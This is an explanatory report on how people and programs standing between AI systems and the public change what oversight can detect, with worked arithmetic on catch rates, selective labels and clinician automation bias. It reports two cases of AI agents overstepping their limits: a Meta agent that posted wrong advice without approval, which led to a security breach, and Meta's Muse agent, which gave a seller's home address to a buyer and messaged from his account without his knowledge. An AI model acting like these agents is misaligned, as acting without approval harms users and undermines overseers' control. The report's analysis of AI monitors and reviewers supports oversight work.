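# How the people and software between AI systems and the public change what oversight can catch

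## What stands between an AI system and the people it affects?

Much of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce, including text, scores, recommendations and commands, reaches the public indirectly. A doctor reads an AI's suggestion before treating the patient. A payment program takes a figure that an AI read off an invoice and sends the money. The doctor and the payment program are both intermediaries, meaning people or programs that receive an AI output and accept, change, block or act on it before anyone feels the effect. The affected person, who feels that effect, often doesn't see the output or know that AI had a part in it. Oversight of AI means finding and correcting errors and harms. Intermediaries change how many errors there are to find and where overseers have to look for them.

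### The Meta incident of March 2026

In March 2026 an employee who trusted a wrong answer set off a security breach at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Mann's account in The Information, *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, drew on internal messages and an incident report. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer gave it to an in-house AI agent, an AI system with tools that let it take actions as well as write text. The agent posted a wrong answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, the employee who had asked then did what the post recommended. For almost two hours, unauthorized engineers could open systems that held sensitive company and user data. Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level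 on its severity scale.

Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* quotes a Meta spokesperson defending the agent on the grounds that it "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". The spokesperson also said that other checks by the engineer who followed the advice would have prevented the breach. A footer marked the post as automated, and the employee's reply in the thread showed that they knew this.

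This description of the agent is nearly right. The agent did post without permission, and a monitor that compared its posts with its approvals would have raised an alarm. But a monitor that checked whether the agent had altered settings or deleted files would have found nothing, because a person made the change. The advice would have been dangerous even with permission. If the first engineer had glanced at the post and approved it, the same breach could have followed, with no unauthorized post on record. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, says in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent needed no privileged access: "It just needed a human to trust its output." Kairinos has a product to sell, but the facts of the case support his remark.

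It is less clear how much the advice contributed to the breach. Engadget reports that Meta's internal account says other, unspecified issues contributed, and that a source knew of no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. The AI Incident Database, an open catalogue of AI failures, bases its entry, *Incident 1471* (2026), on a single news story, which itself followed one by The Information. Incident monitoring often relies on the press in this way. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) gathered the views of more than 250 workshop participants for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and one participant complained that the incidents people monitor depend heavily on news coverage.

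In a later case, nobody stood between the agent and the people it affected. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, describes how Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse, Meta's consumer agent, sell a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse struck a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer turned up late at night, sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb knew about none of this at the time. The agent took every harmful step itself, and an overseer who read its messages would see the error. In the forum case, the same overseer would see a technical answer that only someone who knew Meta's systems could recognise as wrong, and the damage would not appear in those messages.

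### Four kinds of intermediary

Discussions of AI safety usually call the intermediary a "human in the loop", a phrase that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces to several separate traditions. In aviation the human is there to prevent unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning to give feedback that a model can learn from. The phrase now covers all these jobs, though a person can do one well and another badly, and it leaves out software. It is more useful here to classify intermediaries by what they do with the output.

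Sometimes a person reviews an AI system's draft before it is sent. For example, a nurse might read an AI-written reply to a patient's question, correct a dose and send it. The draft and the final reply are both written messages, so anyone who keeps both can compare them to see what the nurse changed.

**A person who acts on advice.** One example is a driver who takes the turn a navigation app suggests. Others are the Meta employee and the police officers in Durham, England, who from 2017 saw an algorithm's estimate of a suspect's risk of reoffending when deciding between custody and rehabilitation. The officers still made the decision, but they frequently followed the algorithm, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a study by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data. Advice leaves behind no corrected draft,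 only an action, and the record of that action may not mention the advice.

A filter can stand between an AI system and the public, blocking some messages and passing others. For example, a company's mail server might hold back any AI-written message that contains a credit card number and send the rest. The filter applies this rule consistently no matter how many messages it checks, but it catches only the kind of error its designers had in mind. It would still send a message with the wrong delivery date if the message contained no card number.

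**Another program or AI agent** may use the output as its input. An expenses program, for instance, pays the total that an AI read from a photographed receipt. If the AI missed the decimal point, the program pays a hundred times too much unless someone wrote a limit into it. If the next program is an AI agent, the mistake may pass through several more steps before a person sees anything.

Software of this last sort is easy to overlook because much of it seems only to pass information along. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on auditing AI systems, counts the interfaces through which other programs call a model, the "wrappers" that package it for a particular use, output templates and dashboards as intermediaries. A dashboard that turns a risk score of 0.61 into a red label reading "high" has altered the output before any official sees it. Real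 chains mix the kinds. On social media, for instance, an automated system flags a post and a moderator then has seconds to judge it.

An intermediary need not be an overseer. The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Nobody had given the Meta employee that job. Some overseers, in turn, are too removed from individual outputs to be intermediaries. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each decision, from one on the loop, who watches and steps in on exceptions, and one over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Only the human in the loop is an intermediary for every output, though the human on the loop becomes one when stepping in. People who approve every decision start rubber-stamping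 when the volume rises, those who watch for exceptions grow less vigilant over time, and those who review aggregates learn late of harm to any individual.

### Four places to look

An overseer can examine this kind of chain at four observation points, usually with different parties at each. The developer, or provider, makes the model or AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work.

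| Observation point | What an overseer can see there | Who usually stands there | In the Meta incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's output | The text, score or command as the AI produced it | The developer; the deployer, if it keeps logs | The forum post with the wrong advice |
| The intermediary's decision | Acceptance, change, block or action | The professional or other user; the deployer | The employee's choice to follow the post |
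| What is delivered | The reply, payment or act that leaves the chain | The deployer; the affected person | The change that opened the systems |
| The outcome | What happens to people afterwards | The affected person; a regulator, once a report arrives | Almost two hours of open access, with no known misuse |

Meta was developer, deployer and employer at once, so it could in principle look at all four, which most developers cannot do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how abruptly a developer's visibility can end. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had Claude classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls from its customers' traffic. A tool call is a model's request to run code, send a message or use some other program. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible.

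The 73% figure is the share of cases in which a human appeared to be somewhere in the chain, but Anthropic can see only part of that chain. It cannot tell whether a financial trade that Claude orders takes place, or reliably link a customer's separate requests into one session. An agent that seems to run by itself may also have a human reviewer further down whom Anthropic cannot observe, so the true share could be higher than 73%. It could also be lower if Claude misread the signs. The figure doesn't measure how many wrong actions the humans in the chain stopped.

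Deployers and professionals are closer to the decision, but what they know does not automatically reach the developer. Rao and colleagues quote earlier research saying that a developer does not know how its model is used unless a deployer monitors that use and shares what it finds. The usual scheme for collecting information after release also has no obvious category for intermediaries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three categories: data on how customers integrate and use a model, data on the use of applications, and data on impacts and incidents. A nurse's correction or an engineer's misplaced trust would have to appear in the second category, if the application logs it at all.

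The person affected by a decision is closest to its outcome but often the worst placed to explain it. The EDPS points out that people do not always know an automated system had a part in a decision about them, and Rao and colleagues cite work on another obstacle, which is that people may not know they can report a problem. According to *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026), the literature on human oversight usually focuses on whether the operator, such as a judge or physician, exercises sound judgement with AI support, and less on the defendant or patient.

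### Errors, catches and overrides

Suppose that an AI system drafts 1,000 replies to patients and that 100 of them contain a mistake that matters. The error rate, the share of outputs that are wrong before the intermediary touches them, is 10%. A nurse reads all 1,000 and rewrites 80. Each rewriting is an override, a decision to reject or change the AI's output. Of the 80 drafts, 60 really were wrong and 20 were fine. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the intermediary corrects or blocks, so here it is 60 out of 100, or 60%. Provided that the nurse's rewriting adds no new mistakes, the share of wrong replies that reach patients is

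error rate × (1 − catch rate) = 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04,

which makes 40 replies in 1,000.

Precision and recall apply to anything that raises alarms, whether a nurse, a filter or an AI classifier. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, which for the nurse is 60 of 80 overrides, or 75%. Recall, another name for the catch rate, is the share of real errors that set off an alarm, which here is 60 of 100, or 60%. It is easy to raise one by letting the other fall. A nurse who rewrote every draft would make the AI useless, with a recall of 100% but a precision of 10%.

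Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite available evidence that it is wrong. People with this bias catch fewer of the system's errors, even though the system makes just as many. Expertise does not prevent it. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists of varying experience read mammograms less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

Some missed errors have causes other than too much trust. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Client advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to use that authority. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A low number of overrides in such an office is poor evidence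 that the algorithm was accurate, or even that the advisers believed it was.

### A safety check or a screen

There are two competing expectations about intermediaries, and law and industry practice rely on the first, that the intermediary is a safety check. The EU's AI Act treats human oversight as a main way of reducing risk. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* summarises the abilities the Act asks for, which include watching for anomalies, staying alert to automation bias, and disregarding, overriding or reversing the system's output. The reasoning is sound but incomplete. A person who sees an output before it takes effect can still prevent harm that a later audit could only record. One competent check of the advice might well have prevented the Meta breach, for example.

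But the check needs certain conditions, and the EDPS takes four from earlier research: the operator must have a means of intervening, enough information to judge the output, real authority to override it, and intentions that fit the role. The Polish advisers had formal authority but lacked most of the other conditions. In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) adds that how well oversight works depends significantly on how it is designed and carried out in practice.

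A rival expectation is that the intermediary hides errors while making the system look safe. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that "human in the loop" increasingly implies a safety that nobody has examined, and they compare the practice to greenwashing, the use of flattering language about the environment. According to the EDPS, organisations that count on people to catch mistakes may test their systems less thoroughly and put off improving them. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe. The providers assumed that oncologists would spot the bad recommendations, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge them.

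Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, suggests how complete the screen can be. A data-matching program compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for validating each notice, but management set volume targets, and many employees processed notices without proper review. A screen can also shift blame. Meta's statement about its engineer does this to some extent, because it is accurate about who made the change but draws attention away from the wrong advice.

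The same intermediary can be both a check and a screen. The nurse who corrects 60 wrong drafts protects those patients, but also hides 60 of the AI's errors from anyone who counts only the bad replies patients receive. That person finds 40 errors and thinks the AI is more accurate than it is. Whether the screen does lasting harm depends largely on whether someone who can improve the system learns about the 80 overrides. The check deserves its reputation only if the nurse's catch rate is high under an ordinary workload.

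## What does an intermediary do to the evidence of an error?

A hospital whose nurses check AI-written replies can count the drafts they rewrote and the complaints that arrive afterwards, but not the drafts that were wrong, because nobody has a list of them. The nurses' work changes what both counts mean, and simple arithmetic shows that either can be badly misleading about how many drafts were wrong.

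### Corrections and complaints

Let N be the number of AI outputs, e the error rate and s the intermediary's catch rate. Let r be the reporting rate, the share of delivered errors that lead someone to complain. Then:

corrections = N × e × s

errors delivered = N × e × (1 − s)

complaints = N × e × (1 − s) × r

Suppose a hospital group handles 100,000 drafts a year, with e = 2%, s = 60% and r = 5%. The AI makes 2,000 errors. Nurses correct 1,200 of them, 800 reach patients, and the patients report 40. A manager who judged the AI by complaints alone would put its error rate at 0.04%, a fiftieth of the true figure.

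There are thirty times as many corrections as complaints, but they show only the product of the error rate e and the catch rate s. An error rate of 6% with a catch rate of 20% would also produce 1,200 corrections, but 4,800 errors would get past the nurses instead of 800. Similarly, if corrections halve the next year, the AI may have improved or the nurses may have stopped reading closely.

| Situation | Errors made | Corrected | Delivered | Complaints, if r = 5% |
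|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 2%, s = 60% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 40 |
| e = 6%, s = 20% | 6,000 | 1,200 | 4,800 | 240 |
| Better AI: e = 1%, s = 60% | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 20 |
| Less attentive nurses: e = 2%, s = 30% | 2,000 | 600 | 1,400 | 70 |

Complaints would distinguish these situations if the reporting rate were known and steady, but it is usually neither. Forty complaints could also come from 4,800 delivered errors if only one patient in 120 reports a problem, and two counts are not enough to work out three unknown rates. Some people don't know that they can report a problem, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that others fear that reporting will count against them. The same paper warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily indicate good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the numbers.

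Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report each time a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or other concern, and it has published the counts for years. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), the cars covered more than 9 million test miles in the latest twelve months, and the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". One good reason is that a company whose drivers take over at the first doubt will report more takeovers than one whose drivers wait, even if both run the same software. The department proposed to replace the takeover count with reports of events that depend less on a driver's judgement, such as hard braking, stranded cars and police notices of traffic violations. It adopted new rules in April 2026. The draft rules dropped the annual takeover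 reports in favour of incident reports, according to TTNews' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*.

The hospital's counts do establish a minimum. If the 1,200 corrections and 40 complaints are all genuine and concern different drafts, the AI made at least 1,240 errors, an error rate of at least 1.24%. A supplier that promised a rate of no more than 1% has broken that promise, whatever the values of s and r. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) applies this reasoning to content moderation at Meta's scale, where successful appeals give a lower bound on wrongful removals. People who report problems are unrepresentative, which makes estimates from their reports unreliable, but as the paper argues, the lower bound still holds, even if it is far below the true number. The counts don't establish a maximum, because a low count of corrections is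 compatible with any number of errors.

### The reviewer's own mistakes

The counts above leave out needless overrides. If f is the share of correct outputs that the intermediary overrides, then

overrides = N × e × s + N × (1 − e) × f.

If f is 1%, the nurses rewrite 980 of the 98,000 correct drafts. The log then holds 2,180 overrides, of which 55% fixed a real error. A small f has a large effect because correct drafts far outnumber wrong ones. If one in ten of these needless rewrites introduces a mistake, there are 98 new errors in addition to the 800 that the nurses missed. The nurses would add more errors than they removed if they introduced mistakes into more than about 1.2% of the correct drafts.

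Two experiments with AI systems as reviewers differ on how much this matters. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), AI overseers judged another AI's work, sometimes with a trace, a detailed record of the steps the worker took. The trace cut the share of flawed work they missed from 1.4% to zero, but raised false alarms on correct work from 39% to 60%. If half the work is flawed, that means 7 more errors caught and 105 more false alarms per 1,000 items. The trade-off is much worse when errors are rare. On the hospital's 100,000 drafts, the same rates would mean 28 more errors caught and 20,580 more false alarms. These rates come from runs in which nobody had labelled the evidence with the option it described, and labelling it cut false alarms by up to 32 percentage points.

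*ReplayRCA* (2026) found that false alarms were rarer and less harmful. AI supervisors could step in while an agent worked. On 25 runs that would have succeeded anyway, all the supervisors rarely interfered except GPT-6 Luna, which did so on 8. The interference did almost no damage, mostly because a supervisor would send a refund or an e-mail in the agent's place and the agent would then finish the task. A needless change to a medical reply may do more harm. The test may also have overstated the supervisors' ability, because all the failing runs came from weaker agents and a supervisor could have scored well by recognising an agent's style without judging its work.

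### A second reviewer

An organisation worried about missed errors may add another check. Suppose two reviewers check in turn, and each can catch 60% of errors. If their misses are independent, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of errors get past both, or 320 of the hospital's 2,000. If the second reviewer trusts the first and passes whatever the first has passed, 40% get through, or 800. The share could be higher if the first reviewer is less careful because someone else will look.

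Between these cases, the result depends on the correlation between the two reviewers' misses, ρ, which is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when they coincide. For two reviewers who each miss 40%, the share that both miss is

0.16 + 0.24 × ρ.

Similar reviewers are likely to miss the same errors. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues this about AI models that review AI-written code. Two models of the same family share architecture and training data, and a reviewer without a separate specification can only check the code against itself. The share of errors that both models miss then approaches the share that either would miss alone.

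Evidence from AI reviewers of scientific papers suggests that different reviewers' misses partly overlap. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted 357 errors into 30 recent preprints in astrophysics and machine learning, then ran twelve AI reviewing systems on them. They knew where every inserted error was, so they could measure catch rates directly, and a hospital could do the same by seeding errors. The best system in each field caught 71% of the inserted errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning, while two small models trained on past reviews caught almost none. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10% on clean copies. Correlations between the detections of pairs of systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. If the hospital's two reviewers were correlated to that degree, between 21% and 29% of errors would pass both. On these figures, a second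 reviewer is worth having but removes noticeably fewer errors than it would if the two reviewers' misses were independent.

Agreement between reviewers is even weaker evidence. Chang and Zhang (2026) prove in *Multi-Agent Screening* that when AI agents judge items through a shared representation, no statistic of their outputs can distinguish a correct consensus from a mistaken one, however many agents take part. If every reviewer treats "twice daily" as a safe dose because their training data presented it as one, their agreement doesn't show that the dose is safe.

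Knowing which reviewer caught which errors is more useful, provided the reviewers read the same drafts separately. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and seeing how many turn up both times, a method called capture-recapture. To estimate how many errors both reviewers missed, the method multiplies the number only the first reviewer found by the number only the second found, then divides by the number both found. If the reviewers' misses are independent, each finds 480 of the hospital's errors that the other misses, and both find 720. The formula gives 480 × 480 / 720 = 320 missed errors, which is the true number. But if their misses have a correlation of 0.54, each finds about 221 errors that the other misses, and both find about 979. The formula then gives 50 missed errors, when the true number is about 579. Reviewers with the same blind spots find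 many of the same errors, which makes them look thorough. Chang and Zhang show that if the reviewers' finds are positively related, the formula gives a minimum for the missed errors. That condition can fail when each reviewer specializes in a different kind of error.

### Selective labels

The missing count of wrong drafts is an example of a general problem, in which the truth is known only for cases that were checked or acted on because of an earlier decision. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes it with the example of bail. A court can find out whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases them. The defendants with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample, and judges may have picked them for unrecorded reasons, such as how they behaved in court. An algorithm that predicts well for these defendants may do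 badly on the rest.

The gap affects some errors more than others. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls advising a small-loans company that wanted to compare an AI with its loan officers. Repayment records showed who was right when an officer had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, but there was no record when the officer had refused a loan that the AI would have approved. If officers turned down 300 of 1,000 applicants and the AI would have accepted 100 of those, anywhere from none to all 100 might have repaid. The existing records cannot narrow that range without further assumptions. D'Amour was commenting on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who prove that uncertainty about the AI's performance grows in proportion to the size of this group.

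A clinician who blocks an AI's recommended treatment creates the same gap, since nobody learns whether the treatment would have worked. With the hospital's drafts, the gap comes from approval. When a nurse overrides a draft, the nurse has at least judged what was wrong with it, but for the nearly 98,000 approved drafts, the only evidence of whether they were right is that a nurse didn't object and, very occasionally, a complaint.

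Comparing decision-makers can recover some of the missing evidence. Lakkaraju and colleagues' contraction method starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge, because their outcomes are known. It removes those the algorithm rates riskiest until the number released matches that of a stricter judge, then compares how many in each group failed to return. The comparison is fair only if both judges received similar cases. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-Makers* extends the idea and sets out when differences between decision-makers determine an algorithm's error exactly and when they give only a range. A hospital could do something similar by assigning drafts to nurses at random and comparing strict nurses with lenient ones. But the method does not work where everyone decides alike. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*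 (2018) points out that cases that look obvious to every human never enter the labelled data. If no nurse ever questions a certain kind of error, comparing nurses will not reveal it.

Measuring how many good cases reviewers missed, without making assumptions about the reviewers, requires judging cases they did not pass on. Chang and Zhang give the example of a hypothetical conference where three AI reviewers pass 200 of 1,000 papers to human experts, who accept 120. The AI reviewers may have found every acceptable paper, or as few as 13% of them if all 800 rejected papers were good too. If the reviewers' finds are positively related, the overlap between them lowers the upper limit to 44%. To estimate the number of good papers among the 800 to within 50, with 95% confidence, the experts would have to read 192 of them, picked at random, which is nearly as many as the 200 they had already read.

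### Verification bias

Medical researchers faced this problem decades before machine learning researchers did. In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes wrote about the distortion, called verification bias, that results when researchers measure a diagnostic test's accuracy only in patients who go on to a definitive examination. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* describes the standard example, the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA exceeds some threshold, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer.

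*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that when mostly positive results are checked, a test's sensitivity (the medical name for recall) looks too high and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) looks too low. Suppose a test flags 200 of 1,000 patients. All 200 have a biopsy, and 100 turn out to be ill. Of the 800 with a negative result, only 80 have a biopsy, and 4 of them are ill. Among the patients who had a biopsy, the test detected 100 of 104 cases, a sensitivity of 96%, and cleared 76 of 176 healthy patients, a specificity of 43%.

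*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes Begg and Greenes' correction, which uses the proportions among checked patients to estimate the results for unchecked ones. Four of the 80 checked negatives, or 5%, were missed cases, so the correction estimates 40 missed cases among all 800 negatives. Sensitivity drops to 71% (100 out of 140), and specificity rises to 88% (760 out of 860).

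This correction works only if the test result alone decided who had a biopsy. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that other patient information often plays a part, which makes the proportions wrong. If doctors chose those 80 because they looked unwell, 5% is too high for the rest. The correction is also unreliable when a study finds few missed cases. If the biopsies had found 2 missed cases instead of 4, the corrected sensitivity would be 83%, and with 8 it would be 56%.

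In the hospital, the nurse's override corresponds to the positive test. If a quality team re-reads only the drafts that nurses changed, every error it finds is one that a nurse caught, so the measured catch rate is 100%. Re-reading a random sample of the approved drafts as well would give the team its equivalent of the 80 biopsies. A related problem occurs when acting on a prediction changes the outcome itself. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) treat both this problem and verification bias as forms of performativity.

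### What outcomes can reveal

An overseer who cannot see drafts or edits might hope to judge the AI by what happens to patients. Information theory sets a limit on this. The mutual information of two quantities, written I(X; Y), measures in bits how much learning one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, proves what is known as the data processing inequality: if X influences Z only through Y, then

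I(X; Y) ≥ I(X; Z).

Let A be the AI's output, D the delivered item and O the outcome. Then I(A; D) ≥ I(A; O), so the outcome carries no more information about the AI's output than the delivered item does. This is because O adds nothing about A once D is known. D and O together therefore carry the same information about A as D alone, and O alone can't carry more than the two together.

The loss of evidence can be large. In the basic example, where nurses make no mistakes of their own, the uncertainty about whether a draft was wrong is 0.141 bits. Learning whether the delivered reply was wrong removes about a third of this uncertainty (0.048 bits), while learning whether the patient complained removes less than 2% (0.002 bits). No statistical method can extract more information from the complaints, though an overseer who has other records can use those too.

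Real cases often violate this condition. If a patient is gravely ill, the AI may draft an urgent reply and the outcome may be bad whatever the nurse sends. The outcome then carries information about the draft that did not come through the delivered reply. The remedy is to compare like cases. If C stands for everything about the case that affects both the draft and the outcome, the inequality becomes I(A; D | C) ≥ I(A; O | C), provided that for cases alike in C the draft affects the outcome only through the reply. In practice nobody records all of C. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) uses a conditional version of this kind to study how private data leaks along a chain of AI agents.

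An experiment in *Lost Before Translation* (2026) illustrates the inequality. AI systems passed information along for 100 rounds, and then an AI presented it to a human reader. On average, 8.7 of the original details survived the 100 rounds, and the final presentation contained 8.8. Hedges and quotations were among the first things lost, so a tentative claim could sound certain by the end of the chain.

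### Edits as a record

The inequality doesn't apply to an overseer who has the edits, and in that case an intermediary can greatly improve the evidence. Suppose the hospital sent the AI's drafts straight to patients, with no nurses to correct them. All 2,000 errors would reach patients, and at the same reporting rate the hospital would receive 100 complaints. With the nurses, it receives only 40, but if the software saves each draft next to the reply that was sent, the hospital also has a record of 1,200 corrected errors. That makes 1,240 recorded errors, about twelve times as many as without the nurses, while 60% fewer errors reach patients. If the software overwrites the drafts, the hospital has only the 40 complaints, less than half the evidence it would have without the nurses.

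A correction is often better evidence than a complaint because it includes the right answer and is made before anyone is hurt. The file of nurses' corrections is useful for finding out what kinds of mistake the AI makes, but it is a poor basis for an error rate because it includes needless rewrites and omits every error the nurses don't recognise.

When a safety driver takes over from a self-driving car during testing in California, the takeover prevents a possible accident and is recorded in an annual report. That record can stop once the company runs a service for the public, because the California DMV notes that companies operating under the deployment permits that allow this did not have to report takeovers.

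## How many AI errors do clinicians stop?

The 60% catch rate for nurses in the hospital example was an assumption. In most experiments that measured the rate directly, clinicians caught fewer than half of the AI's errors.

### Wrong advice on mammograms

The usual benchmark is the experiment with 27 radiologists that the EDPS cites. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked the radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. They made the first 10 correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

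*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) gives the results by experience. When the AI's suggestion was right, all three groups rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%, so even the best group let most of the errors through. However, the readings had no consequences for patients. Radiologists also misread some mammograms without advice, so the wrong suggestions did not cause all of these mistakes.

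Clinicians make an error of commission when they follow a wrong AI suggestion, and an error of omission when they overlook something because the AI did not flag it. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of omissions in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and used an unusually high share of AI errors, but the result suggests that an AI's failure to flag something can mislead clinicians as much as a wrong suggestion.

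### Trained physicians and a chatbot

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary reference sources. Half the physicians, chosen at random, saw the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

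Reviewers who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians averaged 84.9% with sound recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians with sound recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed ones.

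These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. Only half the recommendations were wrong, so if both groups did equally well on the other three cases, the loss on the flawed ones was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician adds that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read a wrong recommendation may have been larger. Physicians were easy to mislead even after 20 hours of training, but the trial can't show whether training helps because every participant had taken the course.

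Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information in general, not a particular deference to machines. The trial's design cannot settle this. The control group received correct advice, so the 14-point difference combines the gain from correct advice with the loss from wrong advice. If physicians with no advice would have scored 80%, for example, correct advice raised scores by about 5 points and wrong advice lowered them by about 7. To isolate automation bias, the trial would have needed one group with no advice and another that heard the same errors from a human colleague.

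*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided level. This harm may have little to do with the advice coming from an AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice written by humans and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label.

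The objection looks largely right about the cause. The cause makes little difference to how many errors get through, because a physician who could be misled just as easily by a colleague is still a weak check on an AI. But it does affect the remedy, because if the problem is wrong information, giving physicians a quick way to check a claim will help more than warning them about machines.

### Mistakes the model made by itself

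In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how physicians responded to a model's natural errors. They built CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first answered without help, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and could change their own answer.

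Over 736 decisions, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they reconsidered their answers with CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question twice, since no group reconsidered its answers without CORA.

CORA was wrong in 92 of the decisions. Working alone, the physicians had answered 48 of those (52%) correctly. After seeing CORA's answer, they kept 31 of those correct answers and corrected none of their 44 wrong ones. Their catch rate, calculated from the paper's counts, was therefore 31 out of 92, or 34%. In the 644 decisions where CORA was right, their accuracy rose from 73% to 90% after they saw its answer.

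Physicians were more likely to reject CORA's wrong answers when they thought no citation supported them. When physicians began with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from CORA, they kept their own in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. They did not reliably notice when a cited passage discussed the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. The numbers are small, though, and physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have judged the citations more favorably.

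Clinicians also reject good advice. In 61 of the 171 decisions where a physician was initially wrong and CORA was right, the physician kept the wrong answer. Sánchez describes a larger gap in a trial by Goh and colleagues, who randomised 50 physicians to diagnose complex cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why physicians using the model scored lower than the model alone. Possible reasons include poor prompts and physicians dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

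### Drafted replies and consultation notes

A clinician reviewing a draft may never form an independent view, which makes the task different from weighing a second opinion. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit AI-written replies to 18 patient messages. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the serious errors in four of the replies. One misspelt a medication's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the last dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

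In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 15 of the 20 physicians missed the child's condition. On average, physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. In the hospital example, catching only one-third of errors would let about 1,330 a year reach patients instead of 800.

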